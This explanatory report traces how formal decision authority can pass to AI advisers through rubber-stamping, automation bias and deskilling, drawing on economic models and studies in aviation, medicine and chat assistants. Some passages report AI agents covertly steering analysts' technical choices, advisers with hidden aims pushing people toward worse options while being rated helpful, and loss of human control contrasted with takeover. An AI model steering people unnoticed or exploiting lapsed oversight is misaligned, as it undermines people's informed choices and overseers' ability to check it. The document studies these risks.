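# How human decision authority could pass gradually to AI advisers

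## What does it mean for an adviser to hold the power to decide?

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a decision which a person has the formal right to make. A doctor may see a suggested diagnosis, a judge a risk score, or a caseworker a proposed ruling on a claim, and each of them can reject it. People also ask chat systems about health, law, money and relationships, although Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, caution that most studies so far measure willingness or self-reported use, not observed reliance. People may stop using their right to decide, lose the skill to use it, or face negative consequences for using it, and the AI's recommendation then becomes the decision in practice.

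Whether authority is passing to AI advisers, whether this is a mistake, and whether it is legitimate are separate questions. An office could let an adviser settle its cases because the adviser judges better than the staff do. Authority would then have passed to the adviser without anyone making a mistake, but the people whose cases it settles might still object that they never agreed to this.

In a hypothetical benefits office, officers decide 1,000 appeals a month from people whose claims were refused. For each appeal, an AI recommends either granting the claim or upholding the refusal. In the first months, the officers often reject its recommendations. Some years later, they sign all 1,000 every month, though the law still gives the decision to the officers.

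### Formal and real authority

Economists developed terms for this in their work on firms and their managers. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In their human examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them.

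In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one project or none. The projects look identical at first, and some are bad enough that doing nothing is better than guessing. With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and with probability e the agent does. If the principal knows, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent knows, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because she expects to gain from it and to lose by guessing. If neither knows, they carry out no project. The agent's proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, and in those cases he has real authority without formal authority.

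In the office, the officer is the principal, the adviser is the agent, and "no project" means that the refusal stands. Suppose that at the start officers get to the bottom of 60% of files and the adviser gets 50% of them right on good grounds, so E = 0.6 and e = 0.5. The adviser's share is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Officers' own knowledge settles 600 appeals a month, the recommendation settles 200, and the last 200 stay refused because neither has a basis for anything else. Some years on, the adviser is much better and the officers check much less: E = 0.1 and e = 0.95. Now the share is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The recommendation settles some 855 appeals and the officers' own knowledge settles 100. (The formula treats the two probabilities as independent. Real files probably aren't like that, since an appeal that baffles the officer is more likely to be hard for the adviser too, and this would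 lower both shares somewhat.)

E would fall so far because the principal gains less from checking when the agent is better informed. Aghion and Tirole derive her effort from the condition (1 − αe)B = g′(E). B is the value to her of her favourite project, and α, the "congruence" between the two parties, is the fraction of B she can expect from the agent's favourite. The left side is her gain from a little more checking, and the right side is its marginal cost. Greater congruence also reduces the gain. With α at 0.95, the rise in e from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts it from 0.525B to about 0.098B. If we assume for simplicity that the marginal cost grows in proportion to E, an officer who sensibly chose 0.6 at the start would now choose about 0.11. Nearly the whole fall follows from the adviser's improvement, without anyone being lazy. Heavier caseloads and urgent deadlines, which Aghion and Tirole also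 analyse, reduce checking too.

The office may well be better off. Not counting the effort of checking, the principal's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, which is 0.79B at the start and 0.91B later. But this depends heavily on α. If a new version of the software lowered α to 0.5, the later figure would drop to 0.53B, and officers who understand a tenth of their files would find it hard to notice.

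In the 1997 model, the agent is a person who works harder when his boss interferes less, because getting his own way is his reward. This feature does not carry over to an AI adviser, which needs no such motive. Its e can rise simply because the vendor ships a better model, and α then measures how well its recommendations fit what a fully informed officer would choose. The rubber-stamping result still holds, because it depends on what the principal doesn't know and hardly at all on what the agent wants.

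### Advice, deference, delegation and abdication

An officer takes advice when she reads in the recommendation that a payslip is missing from the calculation, looks at the payslip and grants the claim. She defers when she signs because the adviser is usually right, adopting the judgement because it is the adviser's without settling the matter herself. Delegation is a deliberate grant of power that has limits and can be withdrawn. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe it as a transfer of authority together with responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. The office's director would be delegating if she issued a written rule that the adviser may settle appeals over small sums, subject to a monthly audit. Abdication is letting the power go without limits, supervision or any way to take it back.

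People in the benefits office deferred a very large number of separate times. Together, these acts look a lot like abdication, though nobody delegated anything. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "AI delegation" for adopting an AI recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or deliberation, which this report calls deference. The distinction matters because a person who merely defers has set no limits that anyone could later enforce.

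The tasks people give an AI system also differ in how much authority they hand over. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gave participants three advisers and asked which, if any, they would turn to for advice on a new task, which they would trust to write a message they could check before it was sent, and which they would let act for them. Drafting is hard to classify because the person reviews the text but the system supplies the wording and the default, as in the benefits office.

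Engineers and regulators more often describe where the person stands relative to a "loop". With a person *in* the loop, nothing takes effect until she approves it. With a person *on* the loop, the system acts while she watches and can stop it. With people *out of* the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) bases the person's role on the level of risk. It reserves the final decision for people in high-risk uses such as surgical robots, and adds that human choices must truly shape the outcome.

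That addition is needed because the loop labels describe only formal positions. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement similar to having a person on the loop, which they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can reverse his choice afterwards at a cost c, which she does only when the loss from that choice exceeds c. A supervisor on the loop who stops five bad rulings a week has more real authority than an officer in the loop who signs everything.

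### Steering through the choice of options

Suppose the officer no longer sees the whole file, because the adviser condenses its eighty pages into one and lists only two of the claimant's five grounds of appeal. The officer may think hard and independently about that page, and even decide against the recommendation, but the adviser's selection may already have shaped most of the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues more generally that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives come up can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

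A randomised trial shows how strongly an AI adviser can influence the choices behind a recommendation. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and then recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or drop an advisory programme. The analysis required four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. Participants chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

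The agent's lean on the final recommendation was also set by coin flip, and its direct effect was modest and statistically unclear (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the earlier, technical choices were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Much of the outcome depended on these earlier steps, however much independence the analysts kept at the last one. Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

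The trial was small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. They also instructed the agent to argue for a side, so the result shows how much an agent that favors one option can influence analysts, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary assistants favor one. Both options were defensible, so the analysts did not err by following the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it.

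A vendor usually supplies the adviser. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, notes that an organisation can rewrite its prompts and workflows but cannot undo the values that the vendor trained into the model. Park models this as a cap on how far the system's recommendations can move from their default, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To make a system switch its preferred option, the cap must be at least 0.51 if the system picks its default 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. In Park's experiments, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) became substantially less able to change its recommendation after such training. The evidence for commercial models is indirect, because outsiders can't compare versions from before and after the training. Still, a director who wants hardship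 to count for more in appeals may find that no instruction makes the adviser give it enough weight. The vendor, which has no contact with claimants, then holds some of the office's real authority.

### Three tests of who really decides

How often officers sign an adviser's recommendations is a poor guide to whether the adviser holds the power to decide. Officers who sign 1,000 out of 1,000 might be checking every file and agreeing with an excellent adviser. Three other questions are more useful for judging who decides.

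One way to measure an adviser's authority is to estimate how often the outcome would differ without it. The office could have officers record their own decision on a random sample of appeals before they see the recommendation. On the figures above, the recommendation settles 200 appeals a month at the start and 855 later. The outcome differs in those where the adviser said to grant, since the refusals would otherwise have stood. However, a raw count of differences overstates the adviser's authority, because pointing an officer to a missing payslip also changes the outcome, and there the officer still decides. The coin flip in the Anthropic trial avoids this problem by varying the recommendation while the evidence stays fixed. Reversing the agent's lean moved the analysts' choices by 72 percentage points. Nobody should do that to real claimants, but the office could use closed files. Officers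 who have gone years without deciding an appeal unaided would also give a poor baseline.

Another question is whether the person could spot a bad recommendation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this inside AI companies by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the staff override. Similar tests already exist in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers know but the laboratory doesn't. In the office, such a test would roughly estimate E. Out of 50 planted errors, officers would notice about 30 at the start and about 5 later. These numbers probably overstate their ability, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

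Asking officers whether the adviser serves them well is not a reliable check. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds that people preferred an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. At least three quarters of the participants still called the advisers helpful. Part of the trouble is automation bias, the habit of following automated advice when other available information shows it is wrong. Working conditions also contribute. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. An officer with a one-page summary and a long queue lacks at least adequate information and time.

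The remaining test is whether the office could withdraw the arrangement. At the start, it could switch the adviser off and the officers would decide appeals as they had the month before. Some years later, the office still has the legal power to switch it off, but the staffing budget now depends on the adviser, the newer officers have never worked an appeal from the raw file, and a backlog would start to build on the first day. In the terms of contingent delegation, c has gone up, and the office will put up with any loss smaller than c. The office as a whole could be unable to withdraw the arrangement even if single decisions were reversible and every claimant could ask for a second look.

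The tests can give different results for the same office. If the adviser settles most appeals, but officers catch planted errors and could take the work back, the arrangement is close to well-supervised delegation, even if nobody has written it down. After some years, the office in the example does badly on all three tests, and its officers keep little more than their formal authority.

### How this differs from a takeover

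Decisions can pass to an AI adviser, as in the benefits office, without the power-seeking, force or deception of the usual AI takeover story. The adviser there may have no aims beyond producing recommendations, and no one in the office resisted it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that human control is a matter of degree.

Each step also had a decent reason. The director bought the adviser to cut waiting times. Officers stopped rechecking files because it so rarely changed anything, managers raised caseloads because files were moving faster, and trainers taught recruits the process that the office actually used. By the earlier arithmetic, the decisions may have improved. But none of these people chose the end result or was in a position to choose it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues have extended this kind of argument from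 single offices to whole societies.

Drift of authority and takeover can also occur together. An office that has stopped checking its adviser's recommendations is exposed if the adviser later becomes untrustworthy, whether because of a faulty update, a vendor with its own priorities or a hidden aim in the system itself.

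## When do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

An officer in the benefits office might approve a wrong recommendation out of automation bias, despite contrary evidence in the file, or because she has nothing better to go on than the adviser's good record. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first in aviation. Experiments with chat systems have found people following wrong advice in both situations. The two can be hard to tell apart.

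### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission if she upholds a refusal because the adviser misread a payslip that she could have checked. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a missing document because the adviser didn't flag it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and half of them had the computer's help. Of 100 events that called for a response, the computer handled 88 correctly, failed to mention six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The researchers told the students who had the computer that it could fail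 but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The details are in a report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*.

Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to mention, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underestimated the computer, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Having doubts about a system in general evidently doesn't make people check it when it is wrong.

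The students with the computer still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events the computer handled well and lost about six on the 12 it mishandled. If people behaved the same way at every error rate, the computer would have stopped being useful once it mishandled about one event in five.

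Complacency is a related problem, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias largely to attention, since people with several tasks give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. They found both problems in experts and novices. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

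Results for training were slightly more hopeful in a further experiment by Skitka, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Students who had learned about the two types of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Ordering students to verify each instruction did not reliably help, nor did adding a second crew member or showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Nothing the researchers tried reduced errors of omission, perhaps because a missing warning gives people no particular moment to become suspicious.

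### Wrong advice in medicine

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees. The students prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients, and each patient's drug list contained one dangerous mistake. Without software alerts, students missed the mistake in 49% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%. When the software failed to flag the mistake and flagged a safe drug instead, students missed the mistake in 78% of cases. They also left out the safe drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without alerts.

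The software included a standard drug reference, which the researchers had told these students to trust over the alerts. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no detectable difference, which counts against the view that divided attention is the whole explanation. Lyell and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it.

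Experienced doctors are vulnerable too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion they saw:

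| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI gave a bad suggestion. The study compared good suggestions with bad ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without AI.

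A small eye-tracking study of errors of omission in the same review did include unaided reading. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without prompts and 39% with them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial of whether doctors trained in AI still follow its wrong advice. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Half of the doctors were offered the original recommendations, and the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted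 serious errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations.

The doctors who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the whole difference in first-choice accuracy came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those was about 29 percentage points lower. The course did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice, but every participant had taken it, so we cannot tell from the trial whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

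It's also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be how people ordinarily treat advice from someone they consider competent.

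### Wrong answers from chat assistants

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants worked on seven puzzles that tempt people to give a quick, wrong answer. Most could consult a chat assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest.

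In the first experiment, participants consulted the assistant on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without an assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one. People with an assistant were also more confident on average (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence was not noticeably lower if they happened to face more wrong answers.

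The 79.8% figure overstates how much the assistant changed people's answers, because many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If we assume that the assistant made no difference on those, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on roughly 27% of the puzzles where people consulted it. This is still a large effect for puzzles that people could check by working them out.

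A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not make people follow wrong advice more often. They followed 74.6% of the wrong answers without the limit and 72.3% with it. The share of correct answers they followed fell from 80.3% to 67.4%, although Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told good advice from bad.

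Money and feedback together helped people judge the assistant's advice. In the last experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They still followed more than half of the assistant's wrong answers, but they overruled 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often. Since the same people received both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which mattered more.

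Sometimes the best response to a question is not to answer it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

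In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. The AI must therefore have displaced many correct answers that people would otherwise have given. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, again with no money at stake.

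The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining a question neither earned nor lost them money. When a reminder of this rule appeared beside every question, people who had AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and people without it declined 41% instead of 32%. Based on the reported rates, those with AI lost about 6 cents per question and those without it lost about half a cent. A final experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, and again almost nobody declined.

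Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible reliance on a good tool cannot explain these results, because the tool was bad. But the participants got no feedback that would have shown them this. The researchers also report that leading models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest question, so a person used to such models could reasonably have expected a good answer. The experiments show that people with access to an AI answer stop saying "I don't know", which harms them when the answer is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether this is foolish when the answer is usually right.

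### Why people sometimes reject algorithms

Some well-known research seems to show people rejecting algorithmic advice rather than following it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They named this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

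Differences in what people had seen of the algorithm's performance explain most of the conflict. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people the algorithm's mistakes, while Logg and her colleagues mostly asked people to weigh advice from an algorithm whose results they had not seen. Later experiments with chat assistants fit this pattern. Participants who received no feedback followed most of the wrong answers, while those who received both feedback and payment overruled twice as many. The alternative to the algorithm also matters, since people may prefer its advice to a stranger's but still prefer their own judgment.

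People in most offices rarely get this kind of feedback. When a benefits officer wrongly upholds a refusal on an AI's advice, the claimant may give up, and then the officer never learns of the mistake. Officers therefore rarely see the errors that cause algorithm aversion, though they might react strongly if they did.

People also seem warier of openly handing a decision to an AI system than of asking it for advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants rejected all three AI advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them. Authority can still pass gradually through advice alone, because a person who would refuse to let an adviser decide may adopt most of what it recommends.

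People do not always follow good advice either. Sánchez discusses a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access apparently failed to benefit from much of the information GPT-4 could have provided. The trial did not measure why, but they might have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

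### When following the adviser is the better bet

An officer can follow her AI adviser every time it is wrong without making a mistake in reasoning, so the word "bias", which implies such a mistake, can be misleading.

Suppose an officer who reads the whole file decides 80% of appeals correctly, an AI adviser gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 appeals, the adviser will be right and the officer wrong in 190 (0.95 × 0.20), and the reverse will be true in 40 (0.80 × 0.05). An appeal is either granted or refused, so exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The adviser is right in 190 of the 230 disagreements, or 83%. If the adviser gets 99% of appeals right, it is right in 198 of 206 disagreements, or 96%.

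An officer who knows these figures, but has no special knowledge of the case, will make the fewest errors by signing every recommendation. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, she would make 50 errors in 1,000 appeals instead of 200. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she loses real authority because she hasn't learned enough to have a view. Here she reads every file and forms a view, but abandons it whenever it differs from the recommendation. Rational deference alone can therefore transfer authority to the adviser.

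The assumption that errors are independent does not matter much. If the officer and the adviser never made errors on the same appeal, the adviser would be right in 200 of 250 disagreements, or 80%. If the officer made every error that the adviser makes, plus others of her own, the adviser would be right in all 150 disagreements. Shared errors strengthen the case for deferring to the adviser, but they also make the officer less useful as a check on it.

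The officer needs evidence about the particular case to overrule the adviser sensibly. When they disagree, the odds are 190 to 40 against her, so the evidence must be nearly five times as likely to appear if she is right as if the adviser is right. With an adviser that is 99% accurate, it must be about 25 times as likely. A payslip that the adviser has plainly misread would easily be enough, but a feeling that the claimant is honest probably wouldn't be.

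An average can also mislead her. Suppose that the adviser is right in only 60% of appeals that involve unusual hardship, while the officer is still right in 80%. She would then be right in 73% of their disagreements about such appeals, and ought to trust herself. An officer who relied on the overall figure of 95% would defer in exactly the cases where she was needed. To avoid this, somebody has to measure the adviser's accuracy separately for different types of case, and tell her. (Accuracy may also not be the only reason for a person to decide, but that is a question about whether deference is justified.)

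By this standard, "bias" fairly describes what happened in the flight simulator. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and the computer was not, so however reliable they thought the computer was, they had no good reason to follow it when it contradicted the gauges. The word also fits the medical students, who could have checked a more reliable source, although looking things up takes time and a busy doctor can't verify every alert. The radiologists are a harder case, because mammograms are often ambiguous and a radiologist who thinks a system is better than she is has some reason to doubt her own reading. The word fits the film questions least well, since most participants had little information of their own to weigh against the AI's answer.

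### What planted errors can reveal

Researchers have to plant errors in the advice, because a good adviser makes too few for a short experiment. As a result, participants get wrong advice far more often than they have reason to expect. The experiments differ in whether participants could check the advice and in what the researchers compared them with.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | How participants could check it | Compared with |
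|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 12 of 100 events, including six with no prompt | Accurate gauges and map | No computer aid |
| Lyell and colleagues | Half of the cases with alerts | Drug reference | No alerts |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after ten correct | Reading the image | Correct suggestions |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Usual medical references | Unaltered advice |
| Shaw and Nave | About half | Working out the puzzle | No assistant |
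| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all | Memory or an outside search | No AI |

These results don't directly show the total harm because the error rates were high. In the first puzzle experiment, the assistant helped people overall even though it was wrong half of the time. People solved 71.0% of puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people without it. If it had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved about 69%. The same habit of following advice can therefore be harmful or very useful, depending on how often the adviser is wrong.

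Results from real breast screening are consistent with this. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the reading workload by 44%. The radiologists in this trial may well have been as inclined to follow a wrong suggestion as those in the Dratsch experiment, but a system in clinical use makes far fewer errors than the simulated one did.

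Rare errors are still a concern. Experiments with frequent errors probably exaggerate the total damage, but they could underestimate how likely people are to follow any particular wrong recommendation, because participants who see obvious mistakes may become suspicious. Someone who has seen hundreds of good recommendations has little reason to be suspicious, and research on complacency suggests that she will check less as her trust grows. In the benefits office, an adviser that is right 99% of the time makes about ten errors in 1,000 appeals. If twenty officers share 1,000 appeals a month, each receives a wrong recommendation about once every two months, and few will find out which one it was.

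## Do people lose the ability to decide without the adviser?

An officer who spots a wrong recommendation still has to decide the appeal herself, and years of approving the adviser's recommendations may have made her worse at it. *Deskilling* means losing the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. Most of the field evidence comes from pilots and from doctors who examine the bowel, and it is mixed.

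### Waiting for the hard case

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who watches a process that mostly runs itself and takes over when it goes wrong. Taking over usually requires unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average, but the automation has removed most of the chances to practice.

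Operators who rarely control a process themselves get worse at it in several ways. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. One who is out of practice overshoots, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. Knowledge of how the process behaves also becomes harder to recall the less often people use it. Operators also need a feel for the current state of the process. On manually run plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone who must take over suddenly can't do that.

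Bainbridge also wrote that when a computer only gives advice, a person who follows it "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'" and reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions alone. Automated plants of the time still employed people who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on these people's skills, which later operators would never have.

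### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

The 1983 paper is mainly an argument. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested part of it in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), which studied 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and scored the pilots' hand-flying and the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of position and diagnosing failed instruments.

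The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During arrivals without the autopilot or its guidance display, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments and from their altitude in five. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised this way. They had more trouble in the busiest phase, after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the manual set-ups.

The pilots then navigated by radio beacons, without the flight computer. All had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Nearly all tuned the equipment correctly and reached the beacon. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind. The others could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what came next,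 both of which the flight computer normally monitors.

The researchers also made instruments fail while the automatic warnings were off. Nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But with a faulty altimeter, five of the 16 pilots did not check the other altimeters. All five strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. When all airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

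Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group, so some of these skills may never have been strong. They had reason to suspect that the skills had declined from disuse, because in a 1971 experiment Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had retained their hand-eye skills well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. In the 747 simulator, pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). This would make sense if actively following the automation helps pilots maintain the skill, but with 16 pilots it could also mean that some were less careful in general.

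In June 2009, Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed probes. The autopilot disconnected. The captain had already left the cockpit to two copilots. "Inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the aircraft, according to the French investigators' report, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a recovery, and all 228 people aboard died.

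The accident closely resembles Bainbridge's hard case, but it is weak evidence that automation erodes skill. AVweb reports that neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so they may have had no such skill to lose. A single crash also can't show how often other crews cope with the same failure.

Regulators have nevertheless treated the loss of manual skill as a real risk. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported more manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automatic systems could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft. Later FAA guidance cites the simulator study for the claim that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced", but the study cannot show how quickly they erode because it measured each pilot only once. RASG-PA's safety advisory *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) cites a survey in which a significant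 number of pilots reported weaker manual skills, though the pilots were assessing themselves.

Comparing airlines might provide better evidence. According to the European regulator, EASA, some airlines have required full automation except at take-off and landing, while others have encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible at lower altitudes.

### Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

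Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the AI was active on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before and after its introduction. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

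A before-and-after comparison does not rule out other causes. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggested that this heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

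The patients may have differed too. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra examinations mainly to the suspension of Poland's national screening programme, which let the centres take more people from waiting lists. They adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean (an unusually good period followed by an ordinary one).

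Results from the days with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors who had AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced, although this difference could be chance. If AI normally raises detection, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with its help. The researchers described the study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

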